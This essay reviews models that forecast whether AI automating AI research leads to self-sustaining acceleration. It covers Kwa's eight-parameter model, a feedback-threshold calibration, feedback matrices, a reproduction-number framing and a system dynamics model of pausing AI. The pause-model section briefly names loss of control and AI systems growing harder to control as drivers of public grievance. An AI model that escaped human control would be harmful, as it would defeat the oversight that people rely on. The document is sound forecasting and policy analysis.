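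| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of A in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 (an uplift of 1.33 to 2) |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the two exponents, α+ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10 percent a year |
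| Computing power, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; yearly growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, based on other forecasting models and on asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project. The simulation draws the uncertain values independently from triangular distributions, which make values near the ends of a range rare. Three of the eight parameters are fixed, including the growth of A, even though Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts (the other is how effective compute translates into automation). The spread of the results therefore doesn't include uncertainty about the growth of A.

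### What drives the result

METR's summary gives late 2032 as the median date for 99 percent automation of AI research, but its discussion of the results gives mid-2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times higher. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates, but thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

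One advantage of a model this small is that readers can nearly reproduce its median by hand. At the starting rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). Going from 50 to 99 percent automation raises f/(1−f) from 1 to 99, which requires 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute. That increase is about 1,000-fold and takes 2.7 years if 1/v is 1.5, but is about 240 million-fold and takes 7.5 years if 1/v is 4.2. Starting from the middle of both ranges, with 37.5 percent automation in January 2026 and 1/v = 2.85, automation reaches 99 percent around September 2031. The simulation's median is roughly a year later, partly because in the simulation, chips and staff grow more slowly after 2029.

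In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, 1/v and β have the largest effects on the date, and the other parameters have modest effects. β matters because the growth rate of efficiency, A, is research output times A^(−β). If research output stays the same, a hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts that growth rate to about 25 percent of its former value when β is 0.3, and to 1 percent when β is 1.

Automation does little to offset rising difficulty. With α = 0.2, raising f from 40 to 90 percent puts six times as many people on each remaining task, but multiplies research output by only 6^0.2, or about 1.4. Growth in chips contributes more. With ζ = 0.7, a 2.6-fold annual increase in computing power nearly doubles research output each year. If efficiency grows fivefold a year, it takes 2.9 years to rise a hundredfold, and in that time growth in staff, chips and automation together would raise research output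 about 14-fold. That is more than enough to offset rising difficulty if β = 0.3, but far too little if β = 1.

By the same arithmetic, the split between labour and computing power barely matters, because both inputs are growing fast. Before counting automation, research output grows 2.24-fold a year with α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7, and 2.18-fold with α = 0.3 and ζ = 0.6.

Even with β at 0.9, the median is only 2034, and 1/v must exceed 3.6 for slow automation to delay it to 2036. David Rein, Kwa's colleague at METR, would start the range for 1/v at 2.1 instead of 1.5. Using the middle of Rein's range adds seven months in the hand calculation.

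### What the model leaves out

The model does not represent research judgement separately. Kwa treats early forms of it as part of the planning that coding already involves, and ignores superhuman judgement. A single automation share could therefore hide a skill that lags behind. In METR's November 2026 tests, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If judgement is the bottleneck in research, 99 percent automation will arrive later than the model predicts. But if AI's judgement becomes far better than any person's, progress after that could be much faster.

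Kwa also leaves out economic feedback. Staff and chips follow fixed paths in the model, so more capable AI can't attract investment to pay for more of them, whereas in Epoch AI's GATE it can. AI also never automates all human work in Kwa's model.

Kwa describes leaving out full automation and assuming that tasks can't substitute for one another as deliberately conservative choices. The Cobb-Douglas function makes the model less conservative, because it implies that unlimited chips would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Lifland finds this implausible, but Kwa doesn't. In Kwa's runs the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold, so the choice of function has little effect on the predicted date.

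Together these choices rule out self-sustaining acceleration before the simulation starts. As f approaches 100 percent, L/(1−f) rises in proportion to (CA)^v. Efficiency therefore adds αv to the exponent on A, and the quantity that separates slowing from runaway growth becomes

r = 1 + αv − β

In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.35/1.5, or about 0.23, and β is at least 0.3. So r is below 1 in every run, and progress would always slow down if staff and chips stopped growing. Kwa's results show no runaway growth because the assumed ranges exclude it, so its absence is not evidence against an intelligence explosion.

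### Objections to the automation curve

Kwa uses the logistic curve because it is the simplest way to turn any number into a share between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that once AI does more than half of the work, each further step in capability automates a constant fraction of what remains.

Not all readers were convinced. One, who like many economists expected bottlenecks to be crucial, added stronger ones to the model and found that they delayed automation by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth in chips mattered much more, and this reader saw no way to judge whether the curve was plausible. Kwa agreed that the shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. Another reader suggested that the share of tasks AI can't do might fall as a power of effective compute. That would change little, because the logistic curve already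 does almost exactly this once automation is high.

Kwa also argued that even rough knowledge of uplift limits how flat the curve can be. If AI could automate at most 20 percent of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5 percent a year later, then f/(1−f) was rising at least 2.4-fold a year. One of the AI Futures modellers answered that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. The table extends Kwa's calculation to the rest of the January 2026 range, using 20 percent for the start of 2025 and assuming that f/(1−f) keeps rising at the same rate.

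| f in January 2026 | Yearly rise in f/(1−f) | 99 percent automation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.3-fold | Late 2045 |
| 37.5 percent | 2.4-fold | Late 2031 |
| 50 percent | 4-fold | Spring 2029 |

A lower figure for 2025 would bring all three dates forward, but this range is nearly as wide as the one that led Kwa to abandon time horizon. Kwa's own simulation avoids it by drawing 1/v separately from the starting level, but that only replaces one guess with another. Kwa conceded that forecasters need better data and said the remaining uncertainty is whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones.

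### Fewer parameters and more confidence

The same AI Futures modeller thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability to 99 percent automation before 2040. Kwa's personal forecast was also less certain than the model's. But Kwa argued that modellers shouldn't widen their ranges just to match their overall uncertainty, because a mismatch usually comes from factors the model leaves out. A reader objected that a model's users tend to trust a narrow range, so it is safer to put the uncertainty in the model than in the assumptions behind it.

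The AI Futures Project later moved part of the way towards Kwa's position. In August 2026, it gave coding uplift the most weight and said that whether the trend speeds up matters much less for uplift than for time horizon. This supports Kwa's choice of what to measure, but not necessarily the case for few parameters, since the group kept its large model. Kwa's dates are similar to the larger model's, but this is not strong confirmation, because Kwa took many of the parameter values from existing models.

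### Testing the model

Modellers would normally backtest a model like this by running it from a past date and comparing its output with what happened. Kwa would like to do this but thinks it is probably not feasible. The model is mainly about the effect of automating AI research, and there was hardly any automation before 2025. Comparing the model with earlier years would test the assumptions about staff, chips and rising difficulty, but not the second equation.

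Kwa's model can also be tested against new evidence. In July 2026, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which corresponds to at least 60 percent automation, well above the January range. METR's November estimate, which the AI Futures Project translated into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, is harder for the model to match. In the model, that acceleration is (1/(1−f))^α, where f is the fraction automated. With α = 0.2, an acceleration of 1.7 requires 93 percent automation. The middle values of Kwa's ranges give only about 56 percent by early November, and an acceleration of about 1.2. Even with the highest starting level and the fastest automation in those ranges, f would be about 81 percent, and the acceleration would reach 1.7 only if α were above 0.32.

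Kwa's small model fits the low end of METR's estimate well, where AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold. But if the central estimate is right, the small model was further off than the large one. Discarding the runs that don't match, as the AI Futures Project did with its own model, would leave almost none of Kwa's runs.

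## The case for measuring a single threshold

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's model has eight because both forecast a date. Predicting only whether AI progress could keep speeding up by itself requires fewer. For instance, data on past growth may be enough to estimate only the return to research, λ/β, and not λ and β separately. Once AI does all the research, that ratio is enough to determine whether progress would accelerate.

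Cunningham and colleagues extend this idea to research that people and AI do together. They multiply three quantities, and if the product is above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if AI companies stopped adding staff and chips. They think estimating this product and extrapolating when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important empirical task for judging whether progress will accelerate in this way.

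### Deriving the condition

The loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and the elasticities along the loop multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and that each percent of capability adds 0.3 percent to research effort. That 1 percent gain then adds 0.6 percent to research effort.

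Let q be the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and p the response of research effort to capability. Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments in one quantity. A 1 percent rise in A raises research effort by pq percent, which raises the rate of discovery by λpq percent. In the research equation, a higher A also changes the rate of discovery directly, with an exponent of 1 − β. Adding the two effects gives

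response of dA/dt to A = 1 − β + λpq

The growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A, so it rises with A only if this response is above 1. That requires λpq > β, or

(λ/β) × p × q > 1

The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The boundary for fully automated research is a special case. If each gain in efficiency yields proportionally more AI researchers and they do all the work, then pq = 1 and the condition becomes λ/β > 1.

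Working with elasticities avoids two hard modelling problems. Nobody knows the full equation for how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce discoveries, but the condition depends only on its current slope. The scale used to measure capability doesn't matter either. If a new index gave twice as many points for the same improvement, q would double, p would halve and their product would stay the same.

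The first term is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in research effort by averaging the growth of staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. They assume that companies spend their money where it buys the most research. If companies misjudge where that is, the shares still reflect what they believe.

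### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research to be 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

The estimate of q uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, with capability defined so that each additional point on the index multiplies it by e (about 2.7). On that scale q is about 6.5, which means that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. The estimate assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which may be wrong if some algorithmic improvements work only in large training runs.

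They have almost no evidence on p, the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on this scale, so they work out how large it would have to be for the product of the three terms to exceed 1. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, p would have to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

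A more intuitive calculation gives the same figure. At these values, better algorithms alone add about 7 points to the index each year. Sustaining that pace has required research effort to triple every year, a continuous growth rate of 110 percent. If staff and chips stopped growing, AI would have to supply all of that growth, and 110 percent divided by 7 points is about 15 percent per point.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate what AI has delivered so far. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies disagreed about whether AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. That makes the product a little under 0.6, so progress would slow without outside growth in staff and chips.

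METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The 9 percent is probably too high as an average over the period. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the paper calls it very likely an overestimate. METR's own survey of technical workers found uplifts of 1.4x to 2x, or only 2 to 4 percent per point over 16 points.

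Uplift in engineering also differs from growth in research effort, because research needs chips as well as people. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think p is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In the surveys behind the AI Futures Project's estimates, uplift at Anthropic grew from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If capability was rising by 15 points a year at the time, uplift grew by about 13 percent per point, which is close to the threshold, but adjusting for labour's share lowers this to about 4 percent.

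A second method, which doesn't rely on surveys of uplift, treats p as the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of having better ones. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running AI systems imply that one extra index point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. At the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at the bottom, even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

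Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding had increased its share of research compute 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be small if it started very small. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), the leading AI companies do not systematically report how much compute they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much improvement comes from AI's ideas.

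### How other inputs change the verdict

The 15 percent threshold is as uncertain as the numbers used to calculate it. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely because researchers usually infer it from the improvement that growth in compute can't explain. The table recalculates the threshold for five of these estimates, keeping q at 6.5.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold if research effort triples each year | Threshold if research effort grows fivefold each year |
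|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42 percent | 61 percent |
| 2.5-fold | 18 percent | 27 percent |
| 3-fold | 15 percent | 23 percent |
| 6-fold | 9.4 percent | 14 percent |
| 10-fold | 7.3 percent | 11 percent |

Cunningham and colleagues list all of these growth rates except the sixfold one, which comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the work behind the capabilities index. At sixfold growth the threshold is almost the same as the observed 9 percent. The verdict reverses at about sevenfold growth, above which progress would already be self-sustaining. At tenfold growth the threshold falls to about 7 percent.

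None of these estimates is reliable enough to settle the question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold again, because it means that each gain in efficiency took more work. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the conclusion switches back once research effort grows by more than about 3.7-fold a year. That is plausible, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and companies have been running far more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold figure partly because their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before most of that increase.

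Changing one input at a time also ignores a link between them. With q at 6.5, tenfold algorithmic progress would add 15 points a year to the index. The AI Futures Project estimates that the index's total rise has been about 15 points a year, so training compute would have contributed nothing, even though it has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. For the two contributions to total 15 points, q would have to be about 4. The threshold would then be about 12 percent, above the observed 9 percent, and the verdict would not reverse.

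If index growth is 15 points a year and research effort triples, the threshold is at least about 7 percent, which is its value when better algorithms explain all of the growth. The threshold is higher if some of the growth came from bigger training runs, and how much higher depends on their share.

The formula for the return to research also assumes steady progress. If progress has sped up since late 2025, as METR estimates, dividing the current growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort understates the return, because growth in efficiency has not yet caught up with growth in effort. The calibration could therefore become less reliable as the loop gets stronger, unless researchers estimate the return with a method that allows for acceleration.

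### Several kinds of research and the wider economy

The 15 percent threshold covers only the loop through algorithms. AI also earns revenue that pays for chips, and it can help to design better ones. These loops add to the product from the first, so algorithms have to contribute less. If the economic loops contributed 0.3, an invented figure, the loop through algorithms would need to supply only 0.7, and the threshold would fall to about 11 percent. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of the calibration because they expect those loops to be slower. Including them would also require five more elasticities, which would make a single threshold less appealing.

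Davidson and colleagues give a general way to combine loops when research in one sector helps research in others. They collect the responses in a feedback matrix. Here is a small one with invented numbers:

| | 1 percent better software | 1 percent better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the rate of software progress | +0.8 percent | +0.3 percent |
| Effect on the rate of chip progress | +0.4 percent | +0.7 percent |

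Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because its effect on itself is below 1. But if software and chips both improve by 1 percent, both rates of progress rise by 1.1 percent, which is enough to sustain an acceleration. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, 1.1, measures how strongly the whole system responds when the sectors advance together in the proportions that the feedback loops produce, which are equal in this example. If each sector's effect on the other were halved, the largest eigenvalue would be about 0.93 and progress would slow down.

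In the simplest case, where every sector relies on the same pool of AI labour and adds to it proportionally, this test is whether the sectors' returns add up to more than 1. Returns of 0.6 in software and 0.5 in chip design, for example, would pass. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) used this shortcut, and put the return at around 1 for software and clearly above 1 for both chip technology and chip production. It gave software alone a roughly 50 percent chance of sustaining an acceleration once AI does all the work, and all three together about 90 percent. The three returns are probably correlated, since all would be low if extra intelligence did little to help research.

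Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, they assume full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors. Growth then reaches a singularity within six years.

That result depends on some favourable assumptions, which the same economists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, discuss in a plain-language article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks. Its equations combine tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, so AI workers can keep raising output however scarce human workers become. In an economy with bottlenecks, the tasks that only people can do would hold back the rest, and each additional AI worker would contribute less. Davidson and colleagues think bottlenecks matter, but they also show that automating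 new tasks fast enough could overcome them.

Under the same assumptions, the threshold for the whole economy is surprisingly low. Growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13 percent of tasks in every sector. Automating a task in chip research brings the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns.

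Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily lead to dramatic change soon. Davidson and colleagues note that just above it, output could take many decades to become infinite. Ord adds that output can never become infinite unless the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Davidson and colleagues argue that the quantities in their condition are observable: labour's share of income, the returns to research and the share of tasks that AI has automated. It is doubtful that the last can be observed. Kwa's guesses for AI research alone ran from 25 to 50 percent in January 2026, and the share is harder to define for many other kinds of work in the economy.

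### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe how many new infections each case causes, and an outbreak grows if the number is above 1. Burtsev asks how much further improvement each small improvement in AI causes:

reproduction number = gain × share that gets through ÷ rate at which difficulty rises

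The gain is the extra research productivity that a more capable AI system could provide. Some of it is lost, for example when nobody has time to check the AI's results or when its discoveries never reach the next system. The share that gets through is the fraction of the gain left after these losses. It can be high even if people still do much of the work, as long as they check and use AI's contributions efficiently.

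An example shows why 1 is the boundary. When a company gets slightly ahead of its expected path, the remaining problems are a little harder, which slows it down and shrinks the lead. Its AI is also a little more useful for research, which adds to the lead after a delay. The lead grows if the second effect is stronger.

In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff would speed up both effects equally, so progress would be faster but the reproduction number would stay the same. In reality, extra chips could also raise that number, for example by letting a company test more of AI's ideas, but the model treats that as a separate effect.

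Delay determines how quickly a lead grows. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the lead takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips the company buys. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and the same delay, doubling takes at least 3.6 years. A company just above the threshold might therefore notice nothing unusual for some time.

The acceleration can also end. In Burtsev's model, each research approach has a limit, and difficulty rises steeply near it, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A breakthrough that moves the limit can start another period of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar "growth spurts". If AI speeds up only some of the computations that training requires, the others soon take up most of the time, and speeding up the first kind further hardly helps. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that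 uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

### Why fast progress is not enough

Because outside resources speed up progress without moving the threshold, Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. A company with a reproduction number of 0.5 could progress very quickly by buying more chips every month, while one with a number above 1 could show only ordinary progress.

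METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed is hard to interpret for this reason. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had already addressed part of this objection. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in staff and in computing power for experiments are still possible causes.

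Even if AI caused most of the speed-up, the loop might not sustain itself. AI could double the pace of research once, and the gain could then gradually disappear as research got harder. With fixed staff and chips, this would happen in every run of Kwa's model. To test for self-amplification, researchers would need to know how much each new AI system speeds up work on the next one, and how much harder that work has become.

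It also matters which capabilities are accelerating. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in such narrow abilities, which include much of software and mathematics. The loop depends only on the abilities that help find better algorithms, so it could pass the threshold while AI improved much more slowly at messier work elsewhere in the economy.

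### What the unmeasured gain does to a forecast

Burtsev's simulations show how much can depend on a single missing number. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the limit of the current research approach. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, arrives at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without any feedback, the model reaches AGI in 2050, a date Burtsev chose to roughly match expert surveys. The delay is six months, and the share of the gain that gets through rises from half towards all.

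Only the gain differs between the rows of the table. The second column follows from the model's equations.

| Gain | Highest reproduction number | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Raising the gain from 0.5 to 15 shortens the interval between the two thresholds from 53 years to under six months. The date of AGI changes much less, because feedback has had less time to compound by then. Two forecasters could therefore disagree by only a few years about when AGI arrives but by decades about superintelligence. In the second row, the reproduction number stays far below 1, so feedback never amplifies itself, yet superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

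Burtsev says these are not forecasts. No existing data separately identify the gain, the share that gets through and how fast difficulty rises, so Burtsev chose values to produce different kinds of growth. The two capability thresholds are also arbitrary.

Cunningham and colleagues' calibration can narrow the range only roughly. In Burtsev's scenarios, today's reproduction number is a quarter of the gain. Setting it equal to the product of a little under 0.6 from the survey of Anthropic's engineers gives a gain of about 2.3, while using the product of about 0.2, which adjusts for labour's share, gives about 0.8. Both gains lie between the second and third rows of the table, where the interval falls from 53 years to 12. Even this range depends on Burtsev's guesses about how difficulty will rise.

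### When developers learn from one another

Measuring one developer may not be enough, because improvements spread between developers through published research, shared software and people changing jobs. Burtsev represents this with a matrix like the one for software and chips, except that each row and column stands for a developer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of improvement at either of two labs causes 0.7 units of further improvement at the same lab and 0.4 at the other. Each lab's own reproduction number is 0.7, which is below 1, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But each unit causes 1.1 units across the two labs combined, so progress amplifies itself in the network as a whole.

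Burtsev simulates three such networks, again with illustrative values:

| Network | Research effort compared with the reference | Delay | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs that share little | Same | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem that shares a lot | 20 percent lower | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.8 |
| Global competition between blocs | 20 percent higher | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.45 |

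Global competition reaches AGI first because it involves the most effort. The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence in the least time and with the least effort, although every developer in it starts with a reproduction number below 1. The comparison shows that total investment is a poor guide to how close a group of developers is to the threshold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of openness, since the networks differ in several ways at once.

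Learning between labs complicates the plan to track a single number. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration combines industry-wide growth rates with a survey of one company's engineers, and it has no separate term for what that company learns from its rivals. A regulator who measured the feedback loop within each lab could find every lab below 1 even though the industry as a whole was already above 1.

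## The case for using models to study causes, not to forecast

Burtsev ran simulations with illustrative values to show which kinds of growth are possible, without predicting which will happen. One school of system dynamics goes further and treats the diagram of causes as the main product. Its members run simulations mostly to check the diagram for consistency, because absurd curves probably mean that something in it is wrong. They count finding a missing feedback loop as a result, even if the model never forecasts a date.

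Using models to study causes is attractive for questions about politics, because nobody has measured how strongly the public would react to a serious AI accident or how quickly that reaction would become law. Most forecasting models leave politics out, which avoids the problem, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Some quantitative modellers also see value in studying causes. Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts and considers the model most useful for studying the broad dynamics of automation.

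### Forrester and *The Limits to Growth*

The engineer Jay Forrester began developing system dynamics at MIT in 1956. According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), he applied it first to companies and then to cities, and found that managers could describe their organisations but not predict how they would behave. Forrester (1971) argued that evolution has not equipped people to interpret systems with many interacting feedback loops. He also didn't expect models to predict such systems far ahead. In a 1961 experiment, he ran two identical copies of a model, treating one as the real world and the other as a perfect model of it. Small random disturbances made their behaviour diverge.

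The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) made the method famous. A team at MIT simulated the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution up to 2100, and in its standard run, growth ends in collapse. The team had little data for some of the hundred or so causal links in its model, World3. For the effect of pollution on life expectancy, it tried several possible curves. The model's overall behaviour hardly changed, so the team kept a conservative guess. It concluded that feedback loops determine whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, while the numbers mostly affect when and how fast this happens.

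Economists were unconvinced. Graham (1976), in *Parameter Formulation and Estimation in System Dynamics Model*, notes that economists and experimental physicists, unlike system dynamicists, put much of their effort into measuring parameters precisely. The economist William Nordhaus titled his 1973 critique of Forrester's world model "Measurement Without Data", although in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* he credits the MIT group with trying to make vague ideas explicit and quantitative. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Dennis Meadows, who led the MIT team, overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool.

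In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) ran World3 a million times with randomly drawn parameters. Population varied widely between runs, but more than 95 percent of them had nearly the same shape. This suggests that exact parameter values matter little to the shape of a run, although Vermeulen and de Jongh found in 1976 that changing three of the parameters by 10 percent each was enough to avert the collapse of population.

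Both results can be true. Vermeulen and de Jongh picked influential parameters and moved them together, which rarely happens when a computer draws each one independently. The million runs may reassure a forecaster, but they are less relevant to a government, which could deliberately push several parameters in a helpful direction. Heath and colleagues also varied only the parameter values, and they point out that World3 is almost certain to collapse because it has no separate sector for renewable resources. The stable shape therefore depends partly on an assumption in the equations.

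Similar curves can also have different causes. When the MIT team doubled the world's supply of resources in its model, the simulated world still collapsed, but now mainly because of pollution rather than resource depletion. Someone deciding how to respond would need to know which was the bigger threat, and that depended on the assumed supply of resources.

### A model of pausing AI

A 2026 project at the AI Safety Camp, a three-month online research programme, modelled how countries might reach a treaty pausing AI development. The project aimed to help the campaign group PauseAI and its allies, but did not assume a treaty was the best possible policy. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues published the result, *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, in June 2026.

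The model has three layers. The bottom layer is reality, meaning the technical and market forces that drive AI. These feed into perception, which covers the harm AI is doing now and may do later. Perception feeds into the political response, where activists, industry and public concern shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then slows progress in the bottom layer, completing the feedback loop.

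The main causal chains are:

- more capable AI → better research tools and more investment → faster progress (a reinforcing loop)
- more capable AI → better tools for safety research → greater ability to control AI
- more capable AI → present harms and loss of control → public grievance → regulation → slower progress (a counteracting loop)
- faster progress → an economy that depends on AI → more lobbying against a pause → continued progress (a reinforcing loop)

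AI progress helps safety researchers, but it also produces systems that are harder to control. When AI causes harm, activists speed up regulation and vested interests obstruct it.

Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The continuous scales also smooth out sudden events. Public anger often follows major accidents, which come at unpredictable times, but the model replaces these accidents with an average "incident rate". It therefore cannot show several quiet years followed by a scandal and a rushed law.

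The team first tried to build the model directly in Insight Maker, a simulation tool, but ran into many dead ends. It started to make progress once it wrote down cause-and-effect stories in plain English. Some members searched the literature for evidence for and against each story, while others turned the stories into diagrams and then equations. The team included a variable only if it helped complete a feedback loop in one of the stories, and each story had to be supported by research.

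### Judging a model by whether its results look plausible

WillPetillo and colleagues had no comparable body of evidence for the strength of each link, so they relied on their sense of which outcomes were plausible and reconsidered the underlying logic whenever a simulation produced an implausible one. They acknowledge that stacking so many uncertain claims makes the end result "somewhat arbitrary".

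This procedure does not fit well with Forrester's reason for building models. The Systems Thinker's *Modeling for What Purpose?* explains that system dynamics builds on the reliable part of people's understanding and compensates for the unreliable part. People can often agree on how the pieces of a system work, but they are bad at deducing what the whole will do. The AI Safety Camp team let its expectations about the whole overrule its assumptions about the pieces. If those expectations were wrong, the team could have removed a correct assumption because it produced a surprising result.

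Some outcomes are easy to rule out, such as a simulation in which public anger had already stopped AI development by 2025. When checking for plausibility exposed a gap in the team's understanding, the team went back to the literature rather than only adjusting numbers until the curves looked right.

But many different models can pass such a check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure for regulation equals public grievance minus industry lobbying. Grievance of 0.9 and lobbying of 0.7 would produce a pressure of 0.2, and so would grievance of 0.3 and lobbying of 0.1. The two cases look identical until somebody intervenes. Halving the lobbying would raise the pressure to 0.55 in the first case but only 0.25 in the second. A campaign group deciding whether to spend money on opposing lobbyists would need to know which case it was in, and it couldn't learn that from a plausible curve for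 regulation.

Critics also have less to test when a model makes no dated predictions. METR's November estimate was evidence against the AI Futures Model, but the AI Safety Camp model has no dated predictions for a similar surprise to contradict.

### When a limit catches up with growth

The team also built a much smaller model of what it takes to stop a self-reinforcing process. It contains a capacity, such as AI capability, and a limiter, such as regulation. WillPetillo and colleagues describe its behaviour in words, and these simple equations reproduce it:

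G = capacity − limiter

rate of change of capacity = aG

rate of change of limiter = bG

Here a is how strongly the gap, G, drives further growth in capacity, and b is how quickly the gap leads to new limits. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives

dG/dt = (a − b)G

If b is less than a, the gap widens exponentially and so does capacity. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows in a straight line. If b is greater than a, the gap shrinks towards zero and capacity levels off after a total rise of

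aG₀ / (b − a)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. The table uses invented numbers, with G₀ = 1 and a = 0.5.

| b | Rise in capacity after 10 units of time | After 20 | After 50 | Eventual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.5 | 17 | 112 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | Unlimited |
| 0.55 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that only the ratio of b to a affects the shape of the curve, and that everything else changes its scale. For regulators, this means that strict rules at the outset make the starting gap smaller, but if later rules keep falling behind, the gap still grows, only later. With b = 0.45, halving the starting gap delays its growth by about 14 units of time, after which it widens as before.

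The example gives less support to the view that structure matters more than numbers, because all four rows have the same causal diagram. The diagram shows that regulation counteracts capability, but whether regulation is strong enough depends on a and b, which nobody has measured. Knowing that capacity levels off may not be enough either. If AI became dangerous after a rise of 5, a limiter with b = 0.75 would prevent the danger, but one with b = 0.55 would not.

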